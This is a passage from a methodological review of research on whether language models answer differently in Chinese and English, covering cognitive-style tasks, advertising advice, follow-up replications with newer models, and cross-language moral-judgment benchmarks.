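This evidence has the advantage that the models were not choosing between an "Eastern" and a "Western" option. They also could not have learned the expected result from a published answer key, because the classic human tests score the ratings and not the wording around them. But a model that gives a range when asked for one number has not followed the instructions, and models may follow formatting instructions less strictly in one language than in another. A control with no cultural content could test this, such as asking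 for a single number for the height of a tree in a photograph. If ranges were just as common in the Chinese answers to that question, the explanation would be formatting and not a holistic style.

### Recommending an advertising slogan

To see whether the differences could affect practical advice, the researchers asked GPT to choose slogans for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. One insurance slogan appealed to the individual: "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." The other appealed to the family: "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." GPT was more likely to recommend the family slogan when prompted in Chinese and the individual one when prompted in English.

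This request is more realistic than a collectivism questionnaire, and the result matters to anyone who uses a chatbot for marketing. But the result concerns social orientation rather than reasoning style, since both slogans are equally compatible with analytic or holistic reasoning.

GPT may also have recommended the family slogan in Chinese because it assumed that the customers were Chinese, which would not require the model to have any leaning of its own. A human consultant who received the request in Chinese would probably make the same assumption, and might recommend that slogan because it would sell better to them. Researchers could test this by naming the market in both languages, for example by saying that the company sells only in Ohio. The difference would disappear if it came from a guess about the audience; otherwise, the model would still recommend different slogans for the same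 customers.

Such a guess will often be right, but not always. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang points out that many people use English in Singapore and Malaysia, which are relatively collectivistic, but most English training text comes from individualistic countries such as the United States. A shopkeeper in Kuala Lumpur who asks in English might get advice that suits customers in Chicago. Zhang is more concerned that such users could gradually absorb the values in the answers. The slogan test can't show whether that happens, because it measured only the models' recommendations.

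### An English prompt with a Chinese country label

The last set of experiments added a sentence to the English prompt: "You are an average person born and living in China." A *country label* is a sentence like this one, which tells a model whom to answer as or where the user is from. With the label, the English answers became more interdependent and more holistic, and Dolan reports that they closely resembled the usual answers to Chinese prompts. Lu and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory, so the results are tentative.

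Given the label, a model can produce the pattern even in English, presumably by drawing on what it has learned about Chinese people. A Chinese prompt might work the same way, as a hint about who is asking. But the label and the Chinese prompt could also lead to similar answers for different reasons.

Sun and Wang go further and argue that if a one-line instruction can change the tendencies, they are not intrinsic to the model. This seems too strong to me. People can also answer a questionnaire as they think a foreigner would, and that does not show that they have no habits of their own. The effect of the instruction does show that the models' habits, if the models have any, are easy to override.

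A useful addition would be the opposite combination, a Chinese prompt with a label saying that the respondent is an average American. If the answers looked like the usual English ones, the label would have a stronger effect than the language. If they fell halfway between the usual Chinese and English answers, the language would still have an effect despite the label.

MIT Sloan suggests that an American company that wants to enter the Chinese market could use a label by asking a model to answer as an average person living in China. This is a reasonable way to get ideas, but asking for an "average" person can lead the model to exaggerate what is typical. The experiment also compared the labelled answers only with a model's own answers in Chinese, so a company would still need to compare them with what Chinese customers say.

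### What the comparison establishes

This design has one advantage over any study of bilingual people, which is that each model answered in both languages with the same training, and the researchers cleared the conversation between runs. When Ji and colleagues tested students in two languages, some students had learned English earlier than others or lived in a different country. If a model's answers differ by more than chance, something about the prompt must have caused the difference. There is fairly good evidence that changing the prompt from English to Chinese changed the answers for these versions of GPT and ERNIE on these items.

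It is much less clear what about the prompt mattered. A Chinese prompt differs from an English one in its language, in the translator's choice of words, and in what it suggests about the user. MIT Sloan says that both models process a Chinese prompt directly in Chinese, without translating. That rules out a separate translation step but doesn't show how the models represent the question internally.

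Translation is the easiest of these to check if the materials are available. There were only four syllogisms, so a single awkward translation that changed one answer from "valid" to "invalid" in every run would raise the rejection rate by 25 percentage points. According to Sun and Wang, Lu and colleagues did not release their items or prompt templates, so other researchers cannot examine the wording. Researchers could address this by having several translators independently produce Chinese versions, then checking whether the difference between languages is larger than the differences between translations.

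Because GPT and ERNIE showed similar patterns, the result is less likely to be a quirk of how OpenAI trained one model. The similarity is weaker evidence about models in general. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they expect similar patterns in other models, but they advised caution about generalizing to those models, or even to other versions of GPT and ERNIE. They also tested only Chinese and English, so what looks like a difference between Eastern and Western languages could be a difference between English and all other languages. Testing prompts in Spanish or Hindi would help distinguish these explanations.

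The consistency of the results is a little odd, given how unevenly bilingual people shift. The models may have applied a general picture of how Chinese people think to every question, or Chinese and English texts may differ in all these ways. To choose between these explanations, it would help to know whether the shifts were equally large on every task and whether they also appeared on tasks that few people associate with East and West.

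The study also did not include word grouping, the task that provides the best evidence about Chinese–English bilinguals. None of its seven measures can be compared directly with the mainland students' shift, so it is unclear whether the models shifted less than bilingual people, about as much, or more.

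## Do the results hold for newer models and other tasks?

The results hold only in part. Newer models sometimes answer differently in Chinese and English, but the differences are mostly smaller than those Lu and colleagues reported, and their direction depends on the model and the task. Two follow-up studies tested cognitive style directly. Both teams concluded that the original claim had failed, but their data support only a weaker conclusion.

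### Eight models and new items

In October 2025, Sun and Wang posted a critique of the original study with their own experiments. They tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). They wrote new items based on the published examples and the human studies, set the temperature to 0 and required the models to give a short reason for every answer.

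The table gives the change from English to Chinese, so a positive number means a higher score in Chinese.

| Experiment | Items | Average change, all models | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is this situation to improve? (0 to 1) | 60 | +0.005 | DeepSeek +0.025, Qwen +0.015 |
| Attribution (1 to 7) | 30 scenarios, 4 ratings each | +0.023 | Qwen +0.567, GPT −0.183, ERNIE −0.175 |
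| Syllogisms (yes or no) | 30 | 0 | None |
| How likely is this future for the relationship? (1 to 7) | 30 | −0.004 | GPT +0.23, Kimi −0.30 |

None of the four averages differed significantly from zero. Sun and Wang also repeated the overlapping-circles test with four items, and only ERNIE chose differently in the two languages.

A small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not by itself show that there is none. In the first experiment, the published p-value implies a 95 percent range for the effect of roughly −0.002 to +0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. That range is somewhat too narrow because it treats all the answers as independent, but even a range twice as wide would exclude any shared effect that a user would notice. The ratings did respond to the added line about people growing and changing, which raised them about thirty times as much as the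 language did.

The results for individual models are less consistent. With eight models and four experiments, there are about 32 comparisons, of which one or two would be significant by chance. Sun and Wang found seven significant changes, in five of the eight models, so language probably affects some of these models on some tasks. But four of the changes were upward and three were downward, and GPT-4.1 moved down in one experiment and up in another. Claude, Gemini and Grok showed no significant change in any experiment.

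### Problems with the new tests

Sun and Wang used more items and more models than the original study, and they published their prompts and data. Because the items were new, the models could not have memorised the usual answers. But their tests have other weaknesses, most of which would make a language effect harder to find.

Sun and Wang present their first experiment as a replacement for the three collectivism questionnaires. In a typical item, the model reads about two people in a disagreement and judges how likely their relationship is to improve. This measures expectations of change, which have little to do with whether the self is separate from the group. Sun and Wang therefore retested only one of the original findings on social orientation, the one from the circles.

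In the attribution experiment, the models were told in both languages to respond as an "average Chinese person", so the experiment can show only whether language has an effect beyond that of the label. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar country label made English answers look much like Chinese ones. If a Chinese prompt and a Chinese label both work by suggesting who is answering, we would expect a null result.

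The scoring of that experiment is a bigger problem. Each scenario came with four statements, some blaming personality and some blaming circumstances, and the analysis seems to average all the ratings together. Sun and Wang do not mention reversing the scores for either kind. If there are two statements of each kind, a model that rated the personality statements 5 and the circumstance statements 3 in English, and did the opposite in Chinese, would average 4 in both languages despite a large holistic shift. If the scores were not reversed, Qwen's large increase would mean only that it agreed more with the statements overall in Chinese. Since the data are public, other researchers could settle this by scoring the two kinds of statement separately.

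The instructions may also have made the answers less varied. The sample prompt told the model not to make assumptions about cultural background, personality or environment, and to give a neutral 4 if the scenario lacked detail. But an attribution task is meant to measure how models fill in such gaps. In the experiment on relationships, where models also had to rely only on the details given, every model's average was between 3.0 and 4.0 on the seven-point scale.

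Unlike Lu and colleagues, Sun and Wang required models to give reasons for their ratings, in order to encourage more deliberate answers. A model that has to justify its rating might choose a safer one. However, their sample format puts the score before the reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the score, although the requirement itself might have. Running the same items with and without the requirement would show how much it matters.

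The syllogism results are hard to interpret. Sun and Wang report that the models were right 40 percent of the time on one group of items and 34 percent on another, when guessing on a yes-or-no question would give 50 percent. Models of this generation can handle simple syllogisms, so either the scoring did not measure correctness or the models were answering a different question. Sun and Wang write in one place that the models judged whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and in another that they judged whether it was intuitively acceptable. For Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, the answers in the two languages agreed 87 to 93 percent of the time. That means two to four of the 30 answers changed, too few for an exact test to reach significance even if every change went the same way.

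Sun and Wang changed the models, the items and the instructions at the same time, so if the original effect is absent from their data, any of the three changes could be the reason. The most useful missing experiment is to give the new items to the old version of GPT-4 and the old items to the new models.

Sun and Wang sent their concerns to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. The journal declined to publish them, writing that the critique did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions" to the extent the journal looks for. That editorial decision does not settle who is right. Lu and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Three months later, Zhang and Lu advised caution about other models and versions in remarks to Dolan, which is compatible with most of what Sun and Wang found.

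### GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5

Hu and colleagues used tasks closer to those in the original human studies, including the word grouping task that Lu and colleagues had left out. They tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5. They also prompted two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0, to draw a landscape containing a house, a tree, a river, a person and a horizon, and let them add other objects. In human studies, East Asians tend to add more objects than North Americans and to draw the horizon higher.

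The four cognitive tasks produced six measures. The averages below combine the American and the Chinese model.

| Measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Effect size (d) | Compared with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects drawn | 10.71 | 8.91 | 0.49 | Same direction |
| Height of the horizon, in pixels | 523 | 530 | 0.17 | No significant difference |
| Objects described in a scene | 10.06 | 10.90 | 0.36 | Reversed |
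| Blame on the individual (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 4.74 | 0.23 | Same direction |
| Blame on the group (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 2.93 | 0.34 | Same direction |
| Relational minus categorical pairs | 7.10 | 7.04 | 0.03 | No significant difference |

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues emphasise "Cultural Reversal", in which English prompts produce more attention to context than Chinese prompts do. Only one of the six averages shows this reversal, while three shifted in the same direction as in people. A neutral summary would be that language had small effects that leaned slightly towards the human pattern. Their claim that the models did not switch reliably from one style to the other is better supported.

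The averages also hide differences between the two models. On word grouping, GPT-4o was more relational in Chinese (8.90, compared with 7.30 in English), while ERNIE was more relational in English (6.78, compared with 5.30 in Chinese). Both differences were significant, but they nearly cancelled out in the average.

GPT-4o's shift of 1.60 points happens to be almost the same as the 1.61-point shift among Ji's students in Beijing. If GPT-4o's test had ten sets of words, as Ji's did, about 8% of its groupings changed between languages. This is the closest parallel so far between a model and bilingual people. However, GPT-4o grouped words by relationship far more often than the students did in both languages, and ERNIE shifted towards categories in Chinese, which none of Ji's bilingual groups did.

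The reversal in scene descriptions also came mainly from ERNIE, which mentioned 13.06 objects on average in English and 11.56 in Chinese. GPT-4o mentioned 8.75 and 8.57, not a significant difference. On attribution, however, ERNIE behaved more like people than GPT-4o did. It blamed the individual less in Chinese (4.66) than in English (4.84), while GPT-4o showed no significant change. Neither model was consistently more holistic in one language.

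Several details of the method could produce differences this small:

- **AI scorers.** Other AI models counted the objects in the drawings and descriptions, and Hu and colleagues instructed them in the same language as the original prompt. A scorer might simply count differently in Chinese. A drawing has no language, so scoring every drawing with both sets of instructions would be an easy check. No person checked a sample of the scores.
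- **Length.** In the scene task, the scorers counted everything except the three large fish in front. The measure therefore covers the background, as in the original study, but it still favours longer descriptions.
- **Wording.** The attribution task had only one scenario, and its two versions did not match exactly. The late employee is "Z" in English but has an ordinary name, Xiao Li, in Chinese. A name may make someone easier to picture as a person with a character, and the differences to explain are only 0.06 and 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

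The study also shows how a language can raise ratings in general. Hu and colleagues asked the models how often they would ideally like to have various feelings. Americans tend to value excitement more than Chinese people do, while Chinese people tend to value calm. The models rated both kinds of feeling higher in English than in Chinese: 4.52 against 4.12 for excited feelings, and 4.93 against 4.72 for calm ones. The ratings for excited feelings alone would have looked like the expected cultural difference. ERNIE gave calm feelings an average of 5.00 in English, with no variation across its 100 runs.

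### Captions in Japanese and English

Masuda and Nisbett's original scene study compared Japanese and American participants. In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025) tried a version of it by having GPT-4o caption 5,000 photographs in Japanese and English. They counted a caption as holistic if it began with the background and as analytic if it began with the main object. By this measure, 28.6 percent of the Japanese captions were holistic, compared with 19.8 percent of the English ones.

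The difference is in the direction that human research predicts, but grammar can explain it. Japanese sentences often put the location before the thing that is there. Sabir and colleagues tested this by machine-translating people's English captions into Japanese. The share that counted as holistic rose from 12.3 to 27.5 percent. Translation alone therefore raised the share by 15 points, more than the nine-point gap between GPT-4o's captions, without any change in how people had looked at the pictures.

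The size of the gap also depended on the judge, which was GPT-4o itself. Sabir and colleagues gave it a few labelled captions as examples. With a balanced set of six examples, the gap was nine points, but with five random ones it was four. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, changing the examples turned a gap of about eight points into one of a single point in the opposite direction. Three native speakers read 200 of GPT-4o's Japanese captions and classified 17.8 percent as holistic, while GPT-4o classified 29 percent that way. The English captions had no human ratings, so it is not clear that any gap would remain if people judged both sets.

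The content of the picture mattered more than the language. For a set of photographs taken in Japan, the share of holistic responses rose to 73 percent in Japanese and 58 percent in English. A better test would ignore word order and count how many statements concern the background, as Masuda and Nisbett did with people.

### Does the company's country matter?

A model's answers might depend on who built it as well as on the language of the prompt. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice versions of established psychological scales to versions 3.5 and 4 of both ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot. The American and Chinese models largely reflected the norms, values and cognitive tendencies of their own countries. They also studied people working with the models, and found that users produced more useful, but not more novel, solutions to local problems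 when the model's cultural background matched their own.

Later results support a cultural explanation less clearly. Hu and colleagues found large differences between GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, but often in the opposite direction from what that explanation predicts. The American model grouped words more relationally (8.10 against 6.04), and the American image generator drew more objects (11.53 against 8.10). The Chinese model described more objects, as predicted, but assigned more blame to both the group and the individual. Sun and Wang found no consistent difference between their four American and four Chinese models.

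Surveys of values also count against a simple link with the company's country. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave a standard international survey to eight models, including GPT-5 and two from DeepSeek. When the prompt did not specify a culture, most models' answers were closest to those of the United States. Seven of the eight shifted their answers towards a given country when told to, but they had trouble matching Japan and China.

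The results may conflict because Tan and colleagues tested older models, and Chinese and American models may have become more alike since then. It may also be because Tan and colleagues used scales, which a model can answer from what it has read about a culture, while Hu and colleagues gave models problems to solve. Either way, we cannot learn much about countries by comparing one American company with one Chinese company, because the two companies differ in many other ways.

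### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of original tasks on models released in 2026. The newest model in any related study is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study asked the three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to leave a degree course that one's parents had chosen and paid for. Two other AI models then scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). This measures social orientation, but with realistic requests instead of a questionnaire.

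The design separates the effect of language from that of a country label. When the user wrote "I am from China", the advice averaged 3.50 whether the rest of the prompt was in Chinese or English. Without the label, the advice for Chinese prompts averaged 3.95, so adding the label made it almost half a point more collectivist. If a Chinese prompt works as a hint about where the user is from, it was a much weaker hint than saying so.

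That average covers three models, which may have moved in different directions. Across all the countries in the study, with the label held constant, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly between languages. Jeripity Venkata used only ten dilemmas, translated by Google Translate, and ran the unlabelled English prompts only as an American baseline, so his study does not repeat Lu and colleagues' comparison of unlabelled Chinese and English prompts.

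*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) examines how people and models interpret words like "this" and "that" from different points of view, a task that few people would associate with East and West. In one condition with "that", 81.5 percent of English speakers chose the same answer, while Chinese speakers split 52 to 44.5 percent between two answers. The models' answers hardly differed between the languages. Across four conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one type of answer 64, 58, 40 and 38 percent of the time in English, and 68, 62, 40 and 44 percent in Chinese. The model did not reproduce the difference between the two groups of speakers, which its training text probably seldom discusses.

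Opinions seem to shift more easily with language, though not always. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese on every scale they used. But *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), which scores models on several broad cultural values, reports few significant differences between Chinese and English. The clearest differences were in GPT and DeepSeek, in attitudes to uncertainty, hierarchy and the long term, but not in individualism.

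*Cultural Bias in Generative AI’s Academic Motivation and Mindset Responses*, a conference paper, found that GPT scored lower in Chinese than in English on growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities. This complicates the claim that models expect more change in Chinese. The two findings can both be true, because expecting a situation to reverse is not quite the same as believing that effort leads to improvement. But if they are, "expects more change" is too broad a description of how prompting in Chinese affects a model.

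### Why a hundred runs can mislead

Some of the disagreement may come from what each study treated as its sample. Lu et al. and Hu et al. repeated the same items 100 times in each language. Sun and Wang used temperature 0, so their variation came mainly from having many items. These designs measure different things, and their results can be far apart.

Suppose a model's attribution ratings are 0.2 points more holistic in Chinese than in English, and that its average rating varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2. The effect size is

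d = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.

The usual test statistic, t, divides the difference by its standard error, which is a measure of how uncertain the difference is. A t above about 2 counts as significant. With 100 runs in each language,

t = 0.2 / (0.2 × √(2/100)) ≈ 7.

There is then almost no doubt that the model answers *these items* differently in the two languages. The harder question is whether it would do the same on other items of the same kind. Suppose the language effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical item might shift by +0.7 or by −0.3. To generalise to new items, researchers have to treat the items as the sample, and with *n* items

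t = 0.2 / (0.5 / √n).

| Number of items | t | Chance that the average effect points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | About 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | About 1 in 5 |
| 30 | 2.2 | Less than 1 in 50 |
| 60 | 3.1 | About 1 in 1,000 |

For the same model with the same tendency, t is 7 when testing whether the effect exists on the items used, but 0.8 when testing whether it generalizes to new items. More runs would not raise the second value. A second team that wrote four new items would have about a one in five chance of finding an effect in the opposite direction, and both teams could report highly significant results.

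Lu and colleagues used four syllogisms and four forecasts, and Hu and colleagues used one attribution scenario, so both studies' results could depend heavily on which items they used. Sun and Wang's 30 items make this much less of a risk, but a study of that size would still miss the effect in this example more than 40% of the time. This is another reason not to read "no significant difference" for a single model as "no difference".

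The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. Researchers could estimate the actual value from Sun and Wang's public data by calculating the language effect separately for each item. If it is much smaller than the average effect, a few items would be enough, and the conflict between the studies would need another explanation. The best design would use many items and several runs of each, and analyse variation between items separately from variation between runs.

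### The results by task

The table compares answers to Chinese prompts with those to English prompts, except in the rows on captions and advice, which involve other languages.

| Task | Study | Models | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism questionnaires | Lu and colleagues | GPT-4, ERNIE 3.5 | More interdependent |
| Overlapping circles | Lu and colleagues | GPT-4, ERNIE 3.5 | More overlap |
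| Overlapping circles | Sun and Wang | Newer American and Chinese models | Changed only in ERNIE 4.5 |
| Personal advice, with a country label | Jeripity Venkata | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | In local languages, Claude more collectivist, Gemini more individualist, GPT-5.4 no clear change |
| Attribution | Lu and colleagues | GPT-4, ERNIE 3.5 | More weight on circumstances |
| Attribution | Sun and Wang | Eight models | No overall change, but the scoring could hide one |
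| Attribution | Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 | Slightly more blame on the group and less on the individual |
| Syllogisms | Lu and colleagues | GPT-4, ERNIE 3.5 | More rejections of valid arguments |
| Syllogisms | Sun and Wang | Eight models | No change |
| Expected change | Lu and colleagues | GPT-4, ERNIE 3.5 | More change expected |
| Improvement and future relationships | Sun and Wang | Eight models | No overall change, with small shifts both ways in single models |
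| Word grouping | Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 | GPT-4o more relational, ERNIE less |
| Drawing a landscape | Hu and colleagues | DALL-E 3, iRAG-1.0 | More objects, no clear change in the horizon |
| Describing a scene | Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 | Fewer objects, mainly in ERNIE |
| Captioning photographs | Sabir and colleagues | GPT-4o | Background first more often in Japanese, possibly because of grammar |
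| Interpreting "this" and "that" | *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* | Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Almost no change, although people differ |

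## Do models reach different moral verdicts in Chinese and English?

Models often give different moral verdicts in the two languages, but so far the differences look more like errors and noise than like Chinese moral views. In the largest comparison, models gave a different verdict in Chinese than in English on about a fifth of the items, and their Chinese answers did not match Chinese speakers' judgments especially well.

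Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' ethical reasoning depended on the prompt language, but the models of that time are long out of date.

### Three kinds of moral test

In a sacrificial dilemma, such as the trolley cases, someone dies whatever the respondent chooses. There is no agreed right answer, so if a model answers differently in Chinese and English, the difference is one of preference. Researchers can check whether the model's preferences resemble people's, but a mismatch is not an error.

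Other tests use everyday conflicts, such as whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. Researchers compare the model's verdicts with people's, so the result depends on which people they ask. If Chinese and American participants disagree about an item, a model that agrees with each group in that group's language must give different verdicts in Chinese and English.

The third kind is a benchmark with labelled answers. In one item, someone stops exercising with a trainer because she is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model has to say whether this is a fair reason. The labelled answer is yes. A difference between languages appears as a lower score in one of them, which looks like worse performance. But the labels reflect the norms of the people who wrote them. If they were all English speakers, a model that followed Chinese norms in Chinese would score lower for it.

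### A different norm or a worse answer?

A model might judge in English that a family was wrong to hide a terminal diagnosis from a grandmother, but judge in Chinese that the family was right. The different verdicts may reflect a real difference between communities, since hiding such a diagnosis is more widely accepted in China. Or the model may have misread the Chinese text or lost track of who knew what.

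In the item about the trainer, one model called the reason for stopping fair in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but unfair in Arabic. Its Arabic explanation was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so it made no sense to continue with her. That explanation supports stopping and so contradicts the verdict, which means the Arabic answer can be explained as a plain mistake without assuming an Arab norm.

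The two explanations predict different patterns:

| | The model follows Chinese norms in Chinese | The model is less accurate in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Chinese people's verdicts | Higher when it answers in Chinese | Lower when it answers in Chinese |
| Which verdicts change | Mainly those on which Chinese and English speakers disagree | Also those on which nearly everyone agrees |
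| Direction of the changes | Consistent for a given kind of item | Scattered, or towards one answer whatever the content |
| More capable models | Still show the difference | Show less of it |

Many studies report a *flip rate*, the share of cases whose verdict changes when the language changes. This number cannot separate the two explanations. Suppose a model agrees with the labels on a share *a* of yes-or-no items in English and a share *b* in Chinese. A verdict flips whenever the model is right in one language and wrong in the other, so

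|a − b| ≤ flip rate ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b).

If the model is right 85 percent of the time in English and 75 percent in Chinese, its verdicts can differ between the two languages in 10 to 40 percent of cases, even without any cultural difference.

### Thirteen models and three sets of labels

The most detailed study is *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025; substantially revised in 2026). The revised version tests 13 open-weight (downloadable) models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models come from five families (Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma), and all are much less capable than the strongest models now available. The prompts told each model to reason step by step in the language of the question, so the prompt language and the reasoning language changed together. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026)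 varies them separately.

The study's main strength is that its labels come from three sources. Two of the benchmarks are originally in English. MoralExceptQA has 148 scenarios about when it is acceptable to break a rule, and ETHICS has more than 130,000 items on topics such as justice and common-sense morality. CMoralEval comes from Chinese authors and annotators, and Farid and colleagues used 6,072 of its items. The last benchmark, UniMoral, comes from *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025). For UniMoral's labels, speakers of each language chose between two possible actions. Farid and colleagues used 194 items per language and scored the models' answers in each language against those speakers' choices.

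The table gives averages of the published scores for each model. The scores are weighted F1, which is 1 when a model agrees with every label. If "yes" and "no" are equally common among the labels, random guessing scores about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time scores about 0.33.

| Labels | English | Chinese | English, without Gemma | Chinese, without Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralExceptQA (English origin) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
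| ETHICS, common sense (English origin) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| CMoralEval (Chinese origin) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| UniMoral (native) | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The labels in the first two rows are English, so the lower Chinese scores there could reflect either different norms or lower accuracy. The last two rows are more informative, because a model that adopted Chinese norms in Chinese should do well on them. But models scored higher in English on the native labels, and no higher in Chinese than in English on the labels that Chinese people had written. Taken at face value, this favours the accuracy explanation.

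Google's four Gemma models account for much of the gap. On UniMoral they averaged 0.42 in Chinese, which is worse than guessing. Two scored 0.35 and 0.37, about what they would get by always picking the same option. The smallest Gemma scored 0.82 on the Chinese-origin labels when prompted in English but only 0.40 when prompted in Chinese. It could evidently predict many of the Chinese annotators' judgments, but something about the Chinese prompt kept it from doing so. A formatting problem or a tendency to choose one option seems a more likely cause of the low score than a moral view.

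Without Gemma, the gap on native labels shrinks from 13 points to 5. That is small, since a single model's score on 194 items has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Still, 12 of the 13 models scored higher in English.

On the Chinese-origin labels, Chinese is slightly ahead once Gemma is removed. All four models in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also scored higher in Chinese on these labels. We would expect this if they followed Chinese norms, but none of their Chinese scores was above 0.50, so they may have been guessing. The test may also have become harder when Farid and colleagues converted it from multiple choice. They paired each situation with either the correct or an incorrect action and asked whether that action was moral. An action that is second best in a list can be acceptable on its own, and a model that called it moral would be marked wrong.

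The gap also did not shrink steadily as models got larger, contrary to what a simple version of the accuracy explanation predicts. On UniMoral, the smallest Qwen model did 7 points better in English than in Chinese, and the largest did 11 points better.

In *EMNLP* (2025), a study of models playing the role of teachers, many models, especially those from China, scored higher in Chinese than in English on a test of moral development. Models therefore don't always score higher in English. But the test rewards answers that a theory of development counts as more advanced, so a higher score in Chinese does not mean that the answers were closer to Chinese norms.

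### How native are the native labels?

Awkward translations could lower the Chinese scores on UniMoral. Kumar and Jurgens, who built it, used a language model to write some of the scenarios in English and to rephrase others from Reddit posts. They then machine-translated all of them and checked the translations by hand. Only the human choices are native to each language, although Farid and colleagues say the scenarios are too and therefore rule out translation as an explanation.

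The human choices are also noisy. Three people judged each scenario, and Farid and colleagues used the majority choice as the label. If 60 percent of Chinese speakers prefer one action, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen speakers prefer it is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65.

So about a third of the time, the label would be the choice most Chinese speakers reject. If the Chinese participants disagreed with one another more than the English speakers did, even a model with a perfect understanding of Chinese opinion would score lower in Chinese.

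The participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and Chinese speakers there may not be typical of people in China. Kumar and Jurgens found that the Chinese speakers' moral and cultural values were fairly similar to those of the English and Spanish speakers. The more Chinese and English speakers agree, the less a model would need to change its verdicts to suit each group.

A better test would also score each model's English answers against the Chinese speakers' choices. If a model follows Chinese norms only when it answers in Chinese, its Chinese answers should match those choices better than its English answers do. Because both sets of answers would be scored against the same choices, noise in those choices could not favour one language. UniMoral uses the same scenarios in every language, so this test would need no new human data.

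### Explanations and training text

Farid and colleagues also looked at the models' explanations, since two models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Another AI model rated how strongly each explanation drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, dominated in five of the six languages, including Chinese and English, while the Hindi explanations leaned more towards duty. The Chinese explanations showed no clear emphasis on harmony.

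This suggests that the model reasoned about morality in much the same way in Chinese and English, but the evidence is limited. All the explanations came from one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and people checked the AI rater's work only in English and Hindi. The ten theories do not include Confucian ethics, so the rater would have had to classify an appeal to harmony as something else, such as care or virtue. Some of the prompts also told the model which theory to apply, which would make its explanations more alike across languages.

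In the first version of the study, which used seven models and a different set of languages, Farid and colleagues interpreted the results more culturally. They described English and Spanish explanations as more focused on outcomes, Hindi and Urdu ones as more focused on duty, and Chinese ones as mixed. In the revision, they instead emphasise how similar the reasoning is across languages.

They also tried to trace OLMo-2-32B's answers back to its training data, which is possible because its developers have published that data. They used a search tool to look for phrases in the answers that appeared word for word in the data. Only about 3 percent of the text matched in each language, and almost none of the matching text was in the verdicts themselves. Right and wrong answers overlapped with the training data equally often.

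Farid and colleagues conclude that the model was generalising from many sources rather than copying moral judgments. That is plausible, but their search capped the density of matches at 5 percent, which probably kept the figure low. Verbatim matching would also miss a judgment the model had learned and reworded.

About 89 percent of the web pages that matched Chinese answers were in Chinese. If those pages reflect Chinese norms, a model could pick up the norms from them. But the most frequently matched pages included essay-writing services, a university journal and articles about video-game design, which are not obvious sources of moral norms. A shared phrase also does not show that a page influenced the verdict. And OLMo-2 was trained mostly on English text, so it is a poor guide to models trained on a lot of Chinese.

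### Choosing whom a car should save

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) is the main source on sacrificial dilemmas. It adapts the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million choices from people about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate to put 460 such dilemmas to 19 models in each of 107 languages. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

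The dilemmas measure six preferences: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. Each preference is the share of cases in which the favoured group survives. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six preferences and people's:

misalignment = √Σ (p_human − p_model)².

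The score runs from 0, a perfect match, to about 2.45. Llama 3.1 70B, the best-aligned model, matched people more closely in Chinese (0.38) than in English (0.58). Those scores mean a typical gap of about 16 percentage points per preference in Chinese and 24 in English.

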